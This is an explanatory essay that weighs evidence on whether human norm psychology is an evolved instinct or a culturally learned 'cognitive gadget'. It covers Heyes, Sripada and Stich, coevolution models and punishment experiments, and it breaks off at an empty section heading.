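# Is human norm psychology an evolved instinct or a culturally learned skill?

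## What norm psychology is and how its origin could be tested

Norms are standards of behaviour in a group that its members tend to follow and to uphold by approval, disapproval or sanction. Every known human society has them. Some norms are also laws, such as which side of the road to drive on, but most are unwritten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* gives the examples of how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Norm psychology is the set of mental processes by which people acquire norms, follow them, enforce them and talk about them. Some researchers think these processes evolved genetically for handling norms, while others think children build them from general-purpose learning and what other people pass on.

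A child who has a norm of sharing toys at nursery can recognise giving in many different arm movements, knows roughly when the norm applies (to the nursery's bricks, perhaps not to the blanket she brought from home), hands over toys she would rather keep, and complains when someone else keeps them all. With a dress norm, such as boys taking their hats off indoors, she must also learn whom it applies to. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) gives an example of a greeting norm, in which Victorian children stood up whenever an adult entered the room. Smiles and scoldings may have taught them to do it, but after enough repetition they stood up by reflex and would have found it hard to stop if told to. This reflex doesn't show whether they could have stated the rule.

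Heyes sorts normative behaviour into three kinds. Compliance is doing what the group approves and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting well to people who comply and badly to people who do not. Commentary is saying what people ought to do, may do or must not do. A shared habit counts as compliance only if enforcement or commentary supports it. Using an umbrella in the rain, for example, may be a habit that everyone on a street shares, but it is not compliance if nobody criticises people who go without one.

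Commentary needs language, but compliance and enforcement do not. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, discuss what this means for other species, and Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, replied that animals could be normative in the thinner sense. If newcomers to a troop of vervet monkeys took up the local diet because the residents rewarded it or punished alternatives, the newcomers would be complying and the residents enforcing, even if no monkey had any idea what is typical of the troop.

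Defining the subject by behaviour also separates a group's rules from the rules in its members' heads, though the word "rule" tends to blur the two. A group can have a rule against spitting without every member having a sentence in their head that states it. Even if they all did, those sentences would not fully explain why the group has the rule, which would also depend on the group's history, surroundings and institutions.

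A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while a prescriptive norm is what they require or allow. People blur the two. Heyes cites a study that told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was "not allowed". So when a child in a laboratory objects to an unusual action, she may have grasped a requirement, or she may only have noticed that the action is unusual.

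### Three questions about origin

People who argue over whether norms are "innate" often conflate questions about the content of norms, whether the psychological mechanisms for handling them are specialised, and what kind of selection produced those mechanisms.

Nearly all researchers agree that people learn much of the content of their norms from those around them. Most societies have dress norms, but these range from penis sheaths to powdered wigs. Most also forbid killing and assault and encourage sharing, but they differ widely in how much violence they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minority of researchers model moral learning on theories of innate grammar and allow that a few specific norms, perhaps against incest or intentional harm, are innate too.

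Even if people learn the content of their norms, the mechanism that learns it could be domain-specific or domain-general. A domain-specific mechanism is specialised for one kind of problem, here norms, while a domain-general one serves many, as when the same reinforcement learning teaches a child to reach for a toy and to give one away. In *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, Vogel and Lockwood (2023) argue that researchers should test for specialisation at two levels, the algorithm (what computation the mind performs) and the implementation (which brain tissue performs it). Their evidence suggests that the same form of associative learning can use partly different brain areas for social and non-social matters. Heyes accepted the point and limited her claim of domain-generality to the algorithm. Finding an area of cortex that responds to other people's approval is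 therefore weak evidence that the mind uses a special computation for norms.

Genetic selection is the familiar explanation for any specialised machinery in norm psychology, but cultural selection could also produce it. Cultural selection works on variants that people pass on through social interaction. If groups with one way of thinking about obligations cooperate better than their neighbours and have more learners to pass it on to, that way of thinking spreads, even if nobody understands why it works.

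The main positions differ on the last two questions. On the evolved account, humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for picking up norms, storing them, and motivating people to obey them and punish offenders. The norms themselves are local and learned, and their effects on survival and reproduction over many generations favoured the genes for these mechanisms.

According to Heyes's gadget account, humans inherit small changes in attention, motivation, learning and memory that help children learn from other people about everything, including norms. Each child uses these abilities, through conversation and other interactions, to build a specialised way of thinking about norms. Cultural selection has improved the design of this "cognitive gadget".

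Some positions fall in between. According to the theory of shared intentionality, people inherit a rich and uniquely human capacity for joint goals and attitudes, which serves more than norms. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that people inherit a practical skill with norms that evolved for passing on toolmaking. Others, including Shaun Nichols and Kim Sterelny, doubt that norms need a special way of thinking at all, though Nichols assumes that learners start with rich inherited concepts such as agent, intention and cause.

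Both accounts give culture a role in the origin of norm psychology. Much of the evolved account grew out of dual inheritance theory. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (Houkes, 2012) describes that theory as positing two channels of inheritance, genes and a second channel that carries cultural traits between people, whether or not they are related. Each channel affects selection on the other. But on the theory as Houkes describes it, the basic mechanisms of learning from others came from genetic evolution rather than from social learning, and culture depends on them. Heyes disagrees on this point. She argues that culture did more than create the pressure under which genes for norm psychology evolved, because selection among cultural variants shaped much of norm psychology itself.

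### The poverty–wealth scheme

Defenders of the evolved account usually point out that norms are universal and important, that children adopt them early, and that people follow them even when they gain nothing by it. Heyes accepts all four facts but denies that they settle whether norm psychology has a genetic basis. Societies with similar general-purpose minds and similar problems of cooperation could have developed roughly similar solutions independently. Many important skills have no genes specific to them. Early development is evidence for a genetic basis only if children have not yet had the chance to learn. People can also learn to enjoy an action for its own sake, as the Victorian child may come to enjoy standing up.

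Heyes's alternative extends an argument that the linguist Noam Chomsky made about grammar in the 1960s. If children master something before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, the missing information must have come from elsewhere, most obviously the genes. Chomsky called this shortage "poverty of the stimulus". Heyes adds the opposite case, wealth, and a way to distinguish two kinds of wealth.

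The procedure starts from a particular capacity and the age at which it appears. For instance, children become able to tell prescriptive from descriptive rules at some point between three and five. The researcher then has to find out what those children had experienced beforehand, including what adults said to them, which behaviour adults smiled at, and what happened to children who grabbed things. What adults conveyed unintentionally counts as well as what they taught deliberately. Heyes cites a study in which Western parents discussing a picture book with their children mentioned fairness more often when explaining why in-group members should be helped than when discussing outsiders. If the children's experience was too limited for them to have worked out the distinction, there is poverty, which points to genes, and otherwise there is wealth, which points to learning.

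When children's experience is rich enough for them to learn a capacity, they may learn it culturally or in other ways. A toddler who discovers that grabbing makes other children scream has learned from what those children do, much as many animals could. A child whose grandmother explains that guests eat first draws on what the grandmother knows, and on a custom that may be older than both of them. Heyes reserves "cultural learning" for cases like the grandmother's. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of learning by examining what the capacity varies with. If it varies with conditions that a child can observe, individual learning or simple social learning is enough to explain it. The explanation is cultural if the capacity varies with longer-term features of the society that may be absent while the child is growing up, or that only instruction and conversation can convey.

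The scheme calls for four kinds of comparison. Comparing ages can show whether the capacity appears before or after the relevant experience. Comparing individuals or groups within a society can show whether children who hear more talk about obligations acquire it sooner. Comparing societies can show whether it takes the same form where adults talk to children differently, and comparing species can show which of its ingredients other animals share. These comparisons can also be combined, for example to test whether children everywhere pass through the same steps in the same order. Training studies, which give the experience to some learners and withhold it from others, help to separate cause from association.

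Three of the published commentaries on Heyes's article commended the scheme and, by her own count, none challenged it. But how much information is "too little" depends on what the learner can do. *The language faculty that wasn't* points to computational and mathematical work on language which found learning methods to be much more powerful than researchers had assumed, so some earlier judgments of poverty may have underestimated learning. Evidence of wealth shows that learning could have produced the capacity, but an inherited mechanism might have produced it from the same information. Researchers therefore also need to show that the capacity rises and falls with the opportunity to learn. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, think the evidence favours inherited structure in the mind generally, but they insist that there is no presumption for empiricism or for nativism. That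 seems right for norms as well, so neither side should win by default when the evidence is thin.

### Reading as a worked example

Reading is the best case for trying out the scheme, because we already know that it is learned. Yet it has the signs that people often take as evidence of an instinct. It matters enormously in modern societies. Practised readers cannot switch it off, which is why the printed word "red" slows people down when they have to name the blue ink it is printed in. It also has its own region in the brain, the visual word form area in the left fusiform gyrus, which responds strongly to written material. But *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014) notes that writing is only about 5,000 years old, which left too little time to evolve a brain system devoted to recognising words.

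The four comparisons are consistent with the calendar evidence. To compare ages, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and throughout their first year of school, while the children looked at pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. The children's knowledge of which letters go with which sounds rose sharply over the same period. The group was small, though scanning the same children repeatedly makes up for some of that. *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations in reading* describes a study that followed one group of children for four years. As their reading improved, the region around the word form area became more sensitive to written words. This sensitivity correlated with accuracy in naming familiar words but not with skill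 at reading made-up ones.

Individuals within a society differ in the same direction. According to *Why did humans surpass all other primates?*, adults who had learned to read late showed more grey matter in several brain regions than adults who could not read. The article cautions that thicker cortex need not mean more neurons, and its own comparison of men with little and with more schooling found no difference in the number of neurons in the hippocampal region. Societies without a script have no readers. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning and Cognition* describes the human visual system as organised much like that of other primates, with higher areas that recognise an object despite changes in its size or angle, an ability that is useful for reading letters but far older than writing.

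Genes are therefore heavily involved in reading, though none of them evolved for it. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* calls the leading explanation "neuronal recycling", in which the new skill uses a circuit that already does something similar and competes there with older functions such as recognising faces. Culture supplies the part that a child could never work out alone. A letter's shape doesn't reveal its sound, so someone who already knows the convention has to teach it.

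So a specialised mechanism in the adult mind need not have a specialised genetic basis. Heyes argues that norm psychology resembles literacy in other ways too. Both involve interpreting as well as producing, both take effort to learn and later become automatic, and people vary markedly in both (she compares psychopathy to dyslexia). These resemblances are suggestive at most, since an inherited capacity could have all of them. Writing is too recent for a reading instinct to have evolved, but norms are much older. One commentator on Heyes's article used stone tools to date the first norm gadget to between 1.7 million and 300,000 years ago, which would have left ample time for genetic evolution to take over. The case against a norm instinct therefore has to rest on the comparisons rather than on dates.

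### Which studies bear on which question

| Kind of study | What it can help to decide | What it leaves open on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with infants and young children | When compliance and enforcement begin, and whether familiarity or reward could explain them | Genetic origin, unless someone has also recorded what the children had already seen and heard |
| Comparisons across societies | How much of the content people learn, and whether ways of thinking about norms vary too | Why a feature is universal: shared genes, or similar answers to similar problems |
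| Interviews and surveys | How people sort and justify rules, that is, commentary | The processes behind everyday compliance |
| Studies of children with little access to language, and training studies | Whether a capacity depends on conversation or on some other particular experience | Whether an inherited mechanism guides the learning |
| Studies of newborns and twins | What is present before much learning, and how far genes account for differences between people | Whether the genes in question serve norms or something more general |
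| Brain imaging | Whether norms engage specialised tissue | Whether genes or learning specialised it |
| Computational models | Whether general-purpose learning could produce the behaviour | Whether children in fact learn that way |
| Studies of other animals | Which ingredients are older than humans | The origin of whatever only humans have |

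## The case for an evolved norm psychology

According to Heyes, most researchers who think norm psychology evolved genetically still work within a model that the philosophers Sripada and Stich set out in their chapter *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006). The model has two innate mechanisms specialised for norms, one for acquiring them and one for acting on them.

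### The parts of the model

The acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that indicates a local norm, works out what the norm requires and passes the result to the second mechanism. It starts early in childhood and people cannot switch it on or off, though Sripada and Stich allow that it may gradually shut down after adolescence.

Sripada and Stich leave open which behaviour triggers norm learning. Punishment cannot be the only trigger, because children learn some norms before they have seen anyone punish a violation, and others without ever seeing a violation. The psychologist James Blair suggested that sad faces are the trigger. On his account, when a child does something and her mother looks sad, the child marks the action as forbidden. Sripada and Stich think Nichols refuted this by arguing that sad faces are neither necessary nor sufficient. They find explicit instruction more promising.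 The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards examined records of everyday misbehaviour from a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and a Luo-speaking community in southern Kenya. The children repeatedly heard explicit instructions, commands and threats.

Heyes objects that people's sense of what is right is also influenced by what is merely common, which a mechanism dedicated to requirements should ignore. In one experiment, adults saw fictional hunting tools called "stagnars" of various lengths and read how well each one worked. Their idea of a normal stagnar afterwards was a blend of the lengths they had seen and the lengths that worked well. A defender could reply that the acquisition mechanism uses a bias towards copying the majority, since common behaviour is a fair clue to what a group requires. But researchers think this bias affects everything that people learn from each other,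 so the mechanism would be less specialised than it was meant to be.

The second mechanism stores norms in what Sripada and Stich call the norm database. It might hold vivid cases, such as stealing from a church collection plate or keeping a deathbed promise, rather than sentences. People would then judge a new action by its resemblance to these cases. That would explain why someone can judge the same action differently on different days, since recent events can bring different cases to mind. Sripada and Stich also suspect that people keep "two sets of books", with the database separate from the moral principles they reason about. Someone could then argue herself out of a norm and still flinch when another person breaks it. They admit there is little evidence for this.

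Sripada and Stich also doubt that any norms are innate. Even the best candidate, the ban on sex within the nuclear family, is found in nearly every society but not all. Brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt and in some royal families in Hawaii and the Inca empire. Sripada and Stich prefer to explain recurring norms by weak biases in learning. For example, Nichols compared sixteenth-century manuals of manners from northern Europe with modern etiquette and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived than other rules. Even if disgust makes a rule only slightly easier to notice and remember, that advantage can change a society's norms over many generations.

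The database gives rise to two motives. The first is a motive to comply, which Sripada and Stich call intrinsic because people have it even when they expect no reward and are unlikely to be caught. Other motives sometimes outweigh it, so the model doesn't predict that everyone obeys. The second is a motive to punish offenders. Sripada and Stich found more persuasive evidence that emotions play a role in punishment than in compliance. They cite a study in which low doses of sulpiride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced both anger and people's willingness to punish unfairness.

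### How culture could select for genes

The model doesn't explain why these psychological mechanisms would have evolved. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, propose an evolutionary history. They argue that within the last two million years, human ancestors began to accumulate knowledge over generations, perhaps about tools, fire and food. People who were better at learning from others gained more from this knowledge, and they benefited from copying successful or prestigious people, or the majority.

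Copying made neighbours more alike, which created new opportunities to coordinate. A group whose members all use the same gesture for a viper, or camp in the same place each season, does better than one whose members don't. Failing to pick up the local practice was now a greater disadvantage, so selection favoured people who could recognise what was common in their community and adopt it.

Groups also began to enforce some practices. Members might refuse to help an offender, spread word of the offence or attack the offender. Once enough people do this, an individual is better off obeying than disobeying. Fear of sanctions keeps people obeying whether or not the practice helps anyone, so the same mechanisms can sustain food sharing in one group and the deformation of infants' skulls in another.

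Chudek and Henrich use cultural group selection to explain why so many norms are nevertheless cooperative. Groups with more cooperative norms win wars, have more children, attract migrants or are imitated by other groups, and their norms spread. Biologists usually regard genetic selection between groups as weak, because migration keeps mixing the groups' genes. But cultural differences between groups persist when migrants adopt the norms of their new home.

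This history depends on people who punish, but punishers should lose out to those who cooperate and leave punishment to others, since they enjoy the same cooperation without the burden of punishing. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) propose a solution in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. Punishing takes less sacrifice as offenders become rare, while cooperating takes the same sacrifice however many others cooperate. In a group where nearly everyone behaves, punishers are therefore barely worse off than other people, and a modest amount of selection between groups can offset this disadvantage.

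Genetic evolution is the last step in this account. Where sanctions are common, people who quickly identify and follow local norms avoid punishment and keep the benefits of good standing. Chudek and Henrich think this selected for shame, guilt and pride, and for a tendency to internalise norms, or want to follow them for their own sake. Internalisation protects people from short-term temptation and from wrongly calculating that they will get away with breaking a norm. Better norm-followers then make groups more uniform and sanctions more reliable, which strengthens selection for these traits.

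The account explains several facts that theories based only on kinship or exchange between individuals explain poorly. Some groups cooperate in war and fishing, while others with the same surroundings and technology cooperate in house-building and ritual. Some societies have also greatly expanded the scale of their cooperation over the past 12,000 years. But cultural selection among norms explains these facts by itself. It requires people to learn and enforce norms, and it would work the same way if they did so with general-purpose minds.

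### What the formal models add

A verbal account of evolution can include a step that doesn't work. Internalisation is one step that may not work, because people who care about norms for their own sake will sometimes lose out by following them, while selfish neighbours do not. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) tested this step in a mathematical model. Individuals in the model choose whether to join a collective effort and whether to punish those who don't. They weigh their material payoff against the value of following the norm, and their genes set how heavily the norm counts. Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, and more easily when the norm was to punish free riders.

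Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, extended the model by separating two kinds of sensitivity. One gene, αi, sets how much an individual cares about what the group prescribes. The other, αd, sets how much she cares about matching what others do. Both range from 0 to 1. In each round, an individual who reconsiders her behaviour picks the combination of cooperating or not and punishing or not that gives the highest utility:

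U = [(1 − αi)(1 − αd) · π + αi · N + αd · D] / [(1 − αi)(1 − αd) + αi + αd]

Here π is her material payoff. N is the value the norm attaches to her choices, a fixed amount for cooperating plus a fixed amount for punishing. D measures conformity as the share of her group that made the same choice as she did about cooperating, plus the share that made the same choice about punishing. If αd is 0, the formula reduces to (1 − αi) · π + αi · N. If her αi is 0.3 and her society's norm gives cooperation a value of 0.5, she then gets 0.15 units of utility from the norm when she cooperates. Since she weights material losses by 0.7, she will cooperate as long as doing so lowers her material payoff by less than about 0.21.

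The simulated population had 500 groups of 16, and each generation faced 40 collective tasks. Everyone in a group shared the benefits of cooperation. Cooperating and punishing both lowered an individual's own payoff, and punishers harmed every defector in the group. Groups then left descendants in proportion to how often their members had cooperated, while individuals within the surviving groups reproduced according to their material payoffs. Half of each group then moved elsewhere. Individuals began with values of αi and αd close to 0, so the population was almost entirely selfish at first.

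With these settings, αi rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 when the norm put enough weight on punishment relative to cooperation. More than 80% of individuals then cooperated, and between 30% and 50% punished. Valuing cooperation too highly made it rarer. When the norm valued punishment at 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably if the norm gave it the same value, but reached only about 3% if the norm valued it at 1. Kido and Takezawa suspect that free riders exploit people who internalise a norm that values cooperation so highly. Even where cooperation evolved, only some individuals were "vigilantes" who had strongly internalised the norm. The rest were selfish and cooperated to avoid the vigilantes' punishment.

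Conformity, αd, did not evolve from scratch in this setting, so Kido and Takezawa started with a population that already had it, with an average αd of 0.3. They call this exapted conformity. In biology, an exapted trait is one that evolved for one purpose and later served another, such as feathers, which kept birds' ancestors warm before they were used for flight. Cooperation now evolved under many more conditions. About 60% of individuals cooperated even when the norm put no value on cooperating or punishing, and more than 70% did so in the case that had previously failed. But populations that relied on conformity alone averaged only 39% cooperation, against 86% for those that relied on punishment. Many populations shifted from conformity to punishment as αi rose and αd fell.

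These results depend on the generous assumptions that the norm comes from outside, never changes and is never antisocial. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) describes a model without the last assumption, in which internalisers can also internalise a norm of defection, or die out. Each generation in Kido and Takezawa's simulation also starts with random behaviour. When they let children copy their parents instead, conformity tended to lock groups into defection.

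Still, the models show that a taste for following norms could spread among selfish individuals, though they are much less informative about specialised learning. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that Gavrilets and Richerson's result presupposes an ability to learn norms by reinforcement. Kido and Takezawa describe exapted conformity, which greatly increased cooperation, as a general capacity, and they cite evidence for it in two-year-old children, other primates and birds.

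### A small example and its limit

A made-up example shows why the frequency of punishment matters. Suppose people lose 1 unit each round they obey a norm and are fined 3 units each time they are caught breaking it. An internaliser obeys from the start and loses 1 unit a round. A trial-and-error learner breaks the norm until experience teaches her not to. If the group detects half of all violations, she loses an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units a round while she is learning. If she takes ten rounds to learn, she loses 5 units more than the internaliser, and she has to repeat the process with the next norm.

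If the group detects only a fifth of violations, the learner loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 a round, and the internaliser is worse off by 0.4. The two break even when the group detects one violation in three. Below that point, selection among individuals works against internalisers, and they can spread only if their obedience helps their group enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

However, the fine favours faster learning of norms, whether or not the mechanism behind it is specialised. Suppose that, in the group that detects half of all violations, two faster learners each need only two rounds. One has a mechanism that handles only norms, while the other has a better memory and pays closer attention to people's reactions, which helps her learn faster about everything, including which plants make people ill. Each loses 1 unit more than the internaliser, compared with 5 for the slow learner, so the fine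 gives both the same selective advantage over the slow learner. Someone who learns by watching another person pay the fine may lose no more than the internaliser.

Habit could keep people obeying a norm without a special norm instinct, even when detection is rare and a good general learner would discover the gains from breaking it. Habits can outlast the rewards that formed them, as with the Victorian children who stood up by reflex, and a group full of such people would cooperate just as well as one with the instinct. These payoffs alone therefore don't establish that specialised genes evolved. A defender must also show that general-purpose learning was too slow or inefficient, or that it could not produce a strong enough motive, which is an empirical question.

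### The four arguments from evidence

Sripada and Stich base their empirical case on the observations that norms are universal and important, that they develop early, and that people are intrinsically motivated to uphold them. They write that it is hard to see how these facts could be explained without innate mechanisms. Heyes replies that they never say why the facts require such mechanisms.

Every society has norms, and an innate mechanism would explain why. Sripada and Stich point out that even isolated groups have elaborate norms, and that nothing suggests norms began in one society and spread by contact in the recent past, so norms are very old. Heyes's alternative is that societies converged on norms independently. She concedes that this would be hard to believe if their norms were identical, but their norms differ. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South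 America admire displays of fighting spirit. Societies also differ in how much they rely on norms. Researchers describe India and Japan as "tight", with many strict norms and little tolerance of deviance, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as "loose". But an innate mechanism could also produce tight and loose societies. Heyes accepts that nobody knows how much variation, or what kind, would count against such a mechanism, so the universality of norms gives little support to either account.

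The argument from importance is that norms affect how many children people have, because they govern food, sex, status and the choice of a mate. Heyes agrees that genetic evolution could therefore have favoured something that helps people to handle norms. But it might have favoured what she calls "Small Ordinary" changes, which are slight adjustments to abilities that other animals share, rather than something "Big Special", a complex new mechanism dedicated to norms. The small example above supports her on this point, since a modest improvement in general learning was enough to gain the benefit.

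Early development ought to be the most informative of the four, because it lends itself to a poverty argument. Sripada and Stich cite evidence that children distinguish prescriptive from descriptive rules by the age of three to five. They also cite the psychologist Denise Cummins, who found that children of three and four reason much better about what someone must do than about what is merely the case. By seven or nine, children from different societies already show many of the same differences in norms as the adults. In experiments since 2006, three-year-olds have protested when a puppet did something the wrong way. Sripada and Stich were most impressed that children get angry at people who break rules, although adults seldom, if ever, teach them to. For example, a child who learns that hitting babies is wrong doesn't also need to be taught how to treat someone who hits a baby.

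Heyes answers that children also learn from play and from attitudes that adults reveal unintentionally. The chapter's own evidence supports her. If the toddlers in Kenya and Poughkeepsie heard constant commands and threats, they had many chances to learn how people treat rule-breakers. This doesn't prove that they learned it that way, but Sripada and Stich did not provide the record of earlier experience that a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument needs.

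### Do people punish for its own sake?

As evidence that people are intrinsically motivated to follow norms, Sripada and Stich first cite everyday cases, such as tipping in a roadside restaurant that one will never visit again. Because a sceptic can always imagine a selfish motive in such cases, Sripada and Stich also cite experimental games in which strangers play anonymously for money. People often cooperate even when they know they will play only once, although they would earn more by defecting whatever the other player did.

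Sripada and Stich describe in most detail an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Its 240 participants played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. Each member ended up with 32 units if all four invested everything, and with 20 if nobody invested. A free rider among three full investors got 44, the highest possible payoff.

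In one version of the game, players then learned what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone else. The experimenters changed the groups after each of the six periods, so punishers could not build a reputation or benefit if an offender later behaved better. Even so, 84.3% of participants punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

These punishers had lost money because of the free riders, but Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2004 that people will also pay to punish someone they have merely watched treat a third party unfairly. Sripada and Stich take this as decisive evidence that people punish for the sake of punishing. In another study they cite, viewers of films about wrongdoing preferred endings in which the offender suffered and knew why. The viewers rejected an ending in which he felt real remorse and became a better person, although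 this would presumably have made him less dangerous.

Punishment by bystanders appears to be much less common outside the laboratory. Heyes cites several experiments in natural settings which found that people in Western populations seldom punish on someone else's behalf, at a loss to themselves, when nobody is watching. Ethnographers report that people in small-scale societies rarely punish at a loss to themselves unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their relatives. In the games, an experimenter is always watching, even when the players are anonymous to each other, and some participants may punish to please or impress the experimenter. Heyes gives no rates for the natural settings, so it is unclear how much less common punishment is there. This evidence is also more relevant to Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders than to Fehr and Gächter's players, who had a grievance of their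 own.

Heyes accepts that people have an intrinsic motive to punish. Adults in the laboratory will pay to punish even when they believe the offender will never find out, so they can't be trying to teach the offender a lesson. But she disputes where the motive comes from. People who have often gained by retaliating may carry the satisfaction over to cases where they gain nothing. They may wrongly suspect that they will meet the offender again, or they may have picked up the habit from others. Sripada and Stich do not explain why these sources would be too weak to produce the punishment seen in the games.

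Some of the motive to punish may also be older than humans. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight and come to prefer places where they have fought, which suggests they find aggression rewarding in itself. None of this behavior upholds a norm on a stranger's behalf. But if humans rarely punish on behalf of strangers either, there is less for a specifically human instinct to explain.

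## The case for a culturally learned skill, and positions in between

Heyes's account of norms is one application of a wider thesis about the human mind, which she set out in a 2018 book and summarised in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019). Nobody doubts that people get beliefs and techniques from their culture, but Heyes argues that they also get some of their mental mechanisms from it, including imitation, language and mindreading (attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires to people). In her metaphor, culture supplies the mills of the mind as well as the grist.

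Heyes thinks most human behaviour still depends on mechanisms that other animals share, with only Small Ordinary genetic changes. But adults also have Big Special mechanisms, which they built as children with other people's help. She can therefore agree with defenders of the evolved account that adults think about norms in a specialised way.

### How a child might come to hold the rule "we share"

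Heyes divides norm psychology into implicit and explicit processes. Implicit processes are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, while explicit ones are slower and deliberate, and can use rules. She thinks that in early childhood, compliance and enforcement depend on implicit processes alone.

Suppose a two-year-old hands her brother a brick and her father hugs her. The hug makes her more likely to hand over bricks, just as getting toys made her more likely to reach for them. She can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving something away. Seeing an action can itself be pleasant or unpleasant for her, because other people's actions have often coincided with her own good or bad experiences, as when she ate while others were eating. Rats and birds also learn from each other in this way.

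Eventually she shares even when a hug is unlikely, because the sensations of handing something over have come with smiles so often that they have become rewarding in themselves. Heyes uses this process to explain how people can be intrinsically motivated to comply with norms without having a mechanism dedicated to them.

Enforcement can start just as simply. The girl is used to seeing toys go round at nursery, and one day a boy keeps all the bricks. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, so she feels bad and is unfriendly to him. In effect she has punished him, though she need not have thought his behaviour wrong or meant to change it. Heyes cites evidence that moods with an unrelated source also affect enforcement. People who had watched a video that put them in a good mood gave more and punished less than people whose video had made them angry.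 The girl may also discover that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" get people to do things, and she could shout "Must share!" without any idea of obligation.

Explicit thought becomes more important in middle childhood, when the girl starts to represent what people expect as well as what they do. She realises that her father smiles because he expects her to share, and that her brother grabs because he expected a turn. She can think of an expectation as someone's belief, which takes mindreading, or as a rule of a place or group, such as "at nursery we share". Heyes thinks that people everywhere do both, but that societies differ in how much they rely on each. The girl also learns to reason with the rule. The bricks belong to the nursery, so she has to share them, but the blanket is hers, so she may keep it. Adults and other children help her work this out whenever they comment on what somebody did.

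The rule then helps her understand why she sometimes shares when she doesn't want to, and why she feels uneasy when she hasn't. On Heyes's account, her unease becomes guilt and her irritation with the boy becomes indignation, because she now has concepts with which to interpret them. Guilt is a punishment she feels even when nobody else punishes her. A child without the earlier habits and feelings would have found the rule harder to learn, because it would have explained little about her own life.

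Explicit thought can influence the older processes, but it doesn't replace them. In economic games that depend on trust, telling players about a partner's reputation or character made them learn less from the partner's actual behaviour. Explicit thought also doesn't always guide behaviour. People who had been exposed to institutions that effectively punish stinginess gave more in such games, but they were no more likely to punish other players who gave too little. Heyes argues that if the institutions had taught them that giving is right, both behaviours should have changed, so they had probably just learned what benefited them. Rules that people once applied deliberately can also become automatic with practice. An adult may feel strongly that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions without being able to say why, and this intuition could have begun as a rule they were taught.

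### How culture could refine a way of thinking

Heyes uses "cultural evolution" to mean that cultural variants undergo Darwinian selection, which requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. The term sometimes means only that customs change over time. She illustrates selection with two imaginary groups. In one, more people have a version of the imitation mechanism that handles whole-body movements well. They are better at copying the movements of dancing, stalking prey and throwing spears, so they cooperate better and hunt and fight more successfully. Their group attracts more new members, or gives rise to more new groups, and the better version spreads.

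The same could happen with norms. People in one valley might think of a duty as something a particular person will be angry about, while people in the next valley think of it as something that anyone in a given position must do. The second way of thinking would make it easier to appoint a new night watchman or settle a quarrel between strangers. If the second valley prospered, more children would grow up hearing people talk this way. Heyes allows that lawyers and philosophers deliberately designed their own methods of reasoning about norms, much as mathematicians designed algebra.

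Children have to rebuild a mental mechanism through conversation, stories and correction because they cannot copy it directly from someone else's head. Heyes argues that selection can still work despite the errors this may introduce, because Darwinian selection does not require exact copying. Children also hear the same lessons many times, from parents, other adults and peers, so one source can make up for another. She admits that measuring how reliable this inheritance is would take a new kind of research. Her example of the two groups is also hypothetical, and her article on norms gives no historical case in which one way of thinking about obligation displaced another.

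### Talk, conflict and schooling

Heyes offers several findings as evidence that children learn explicit normative thought from other people. In Western families, parents who use more modal verbs, such as "must" and "may", have children who use more of them. Six-year-olds usually cannot extract the moral of a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult. The quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicted how their comments on moral dilemmas developed. These conversations helped most when the other person asked for the child's opinion, made sure they understood it and discussed conflicts the child had experienced. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning rose steadily with years of formal education.

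Most of these findings are correlations, and each has other possible explanations. Parents pass on genes as well as words, so a talkative family may have talkative children for both reasons. Modal verbs also have uses unrelated to norms, as in "it may rain". Teenagers who already think carefully about dilemmas may draw their parents into better conversations. People who reason well may stay in school longer, and school gives them practice in justifying their answers, the skill that Kohlberg's tests score. Studies of adopted children would help separate the effects of parents' talk from those of their genes, and experiments that assigned some families to talk more about moral conflicts would help show whether such talk causes the differences.

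The story experiment changed what the children did, so it is better evidence of a cause. But it shows only that explaining helps a child find a moral already in the story. It does not show that conversation builds the ability to think about obligations. The other findings, too, mostly concern how much or how well people talk about norms. An inherited mechanism could also need conversation to develop fully. Other people therefore probably improve children's normative reasoning, but the evidence does not settle whether they create it.

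### Objections to the model

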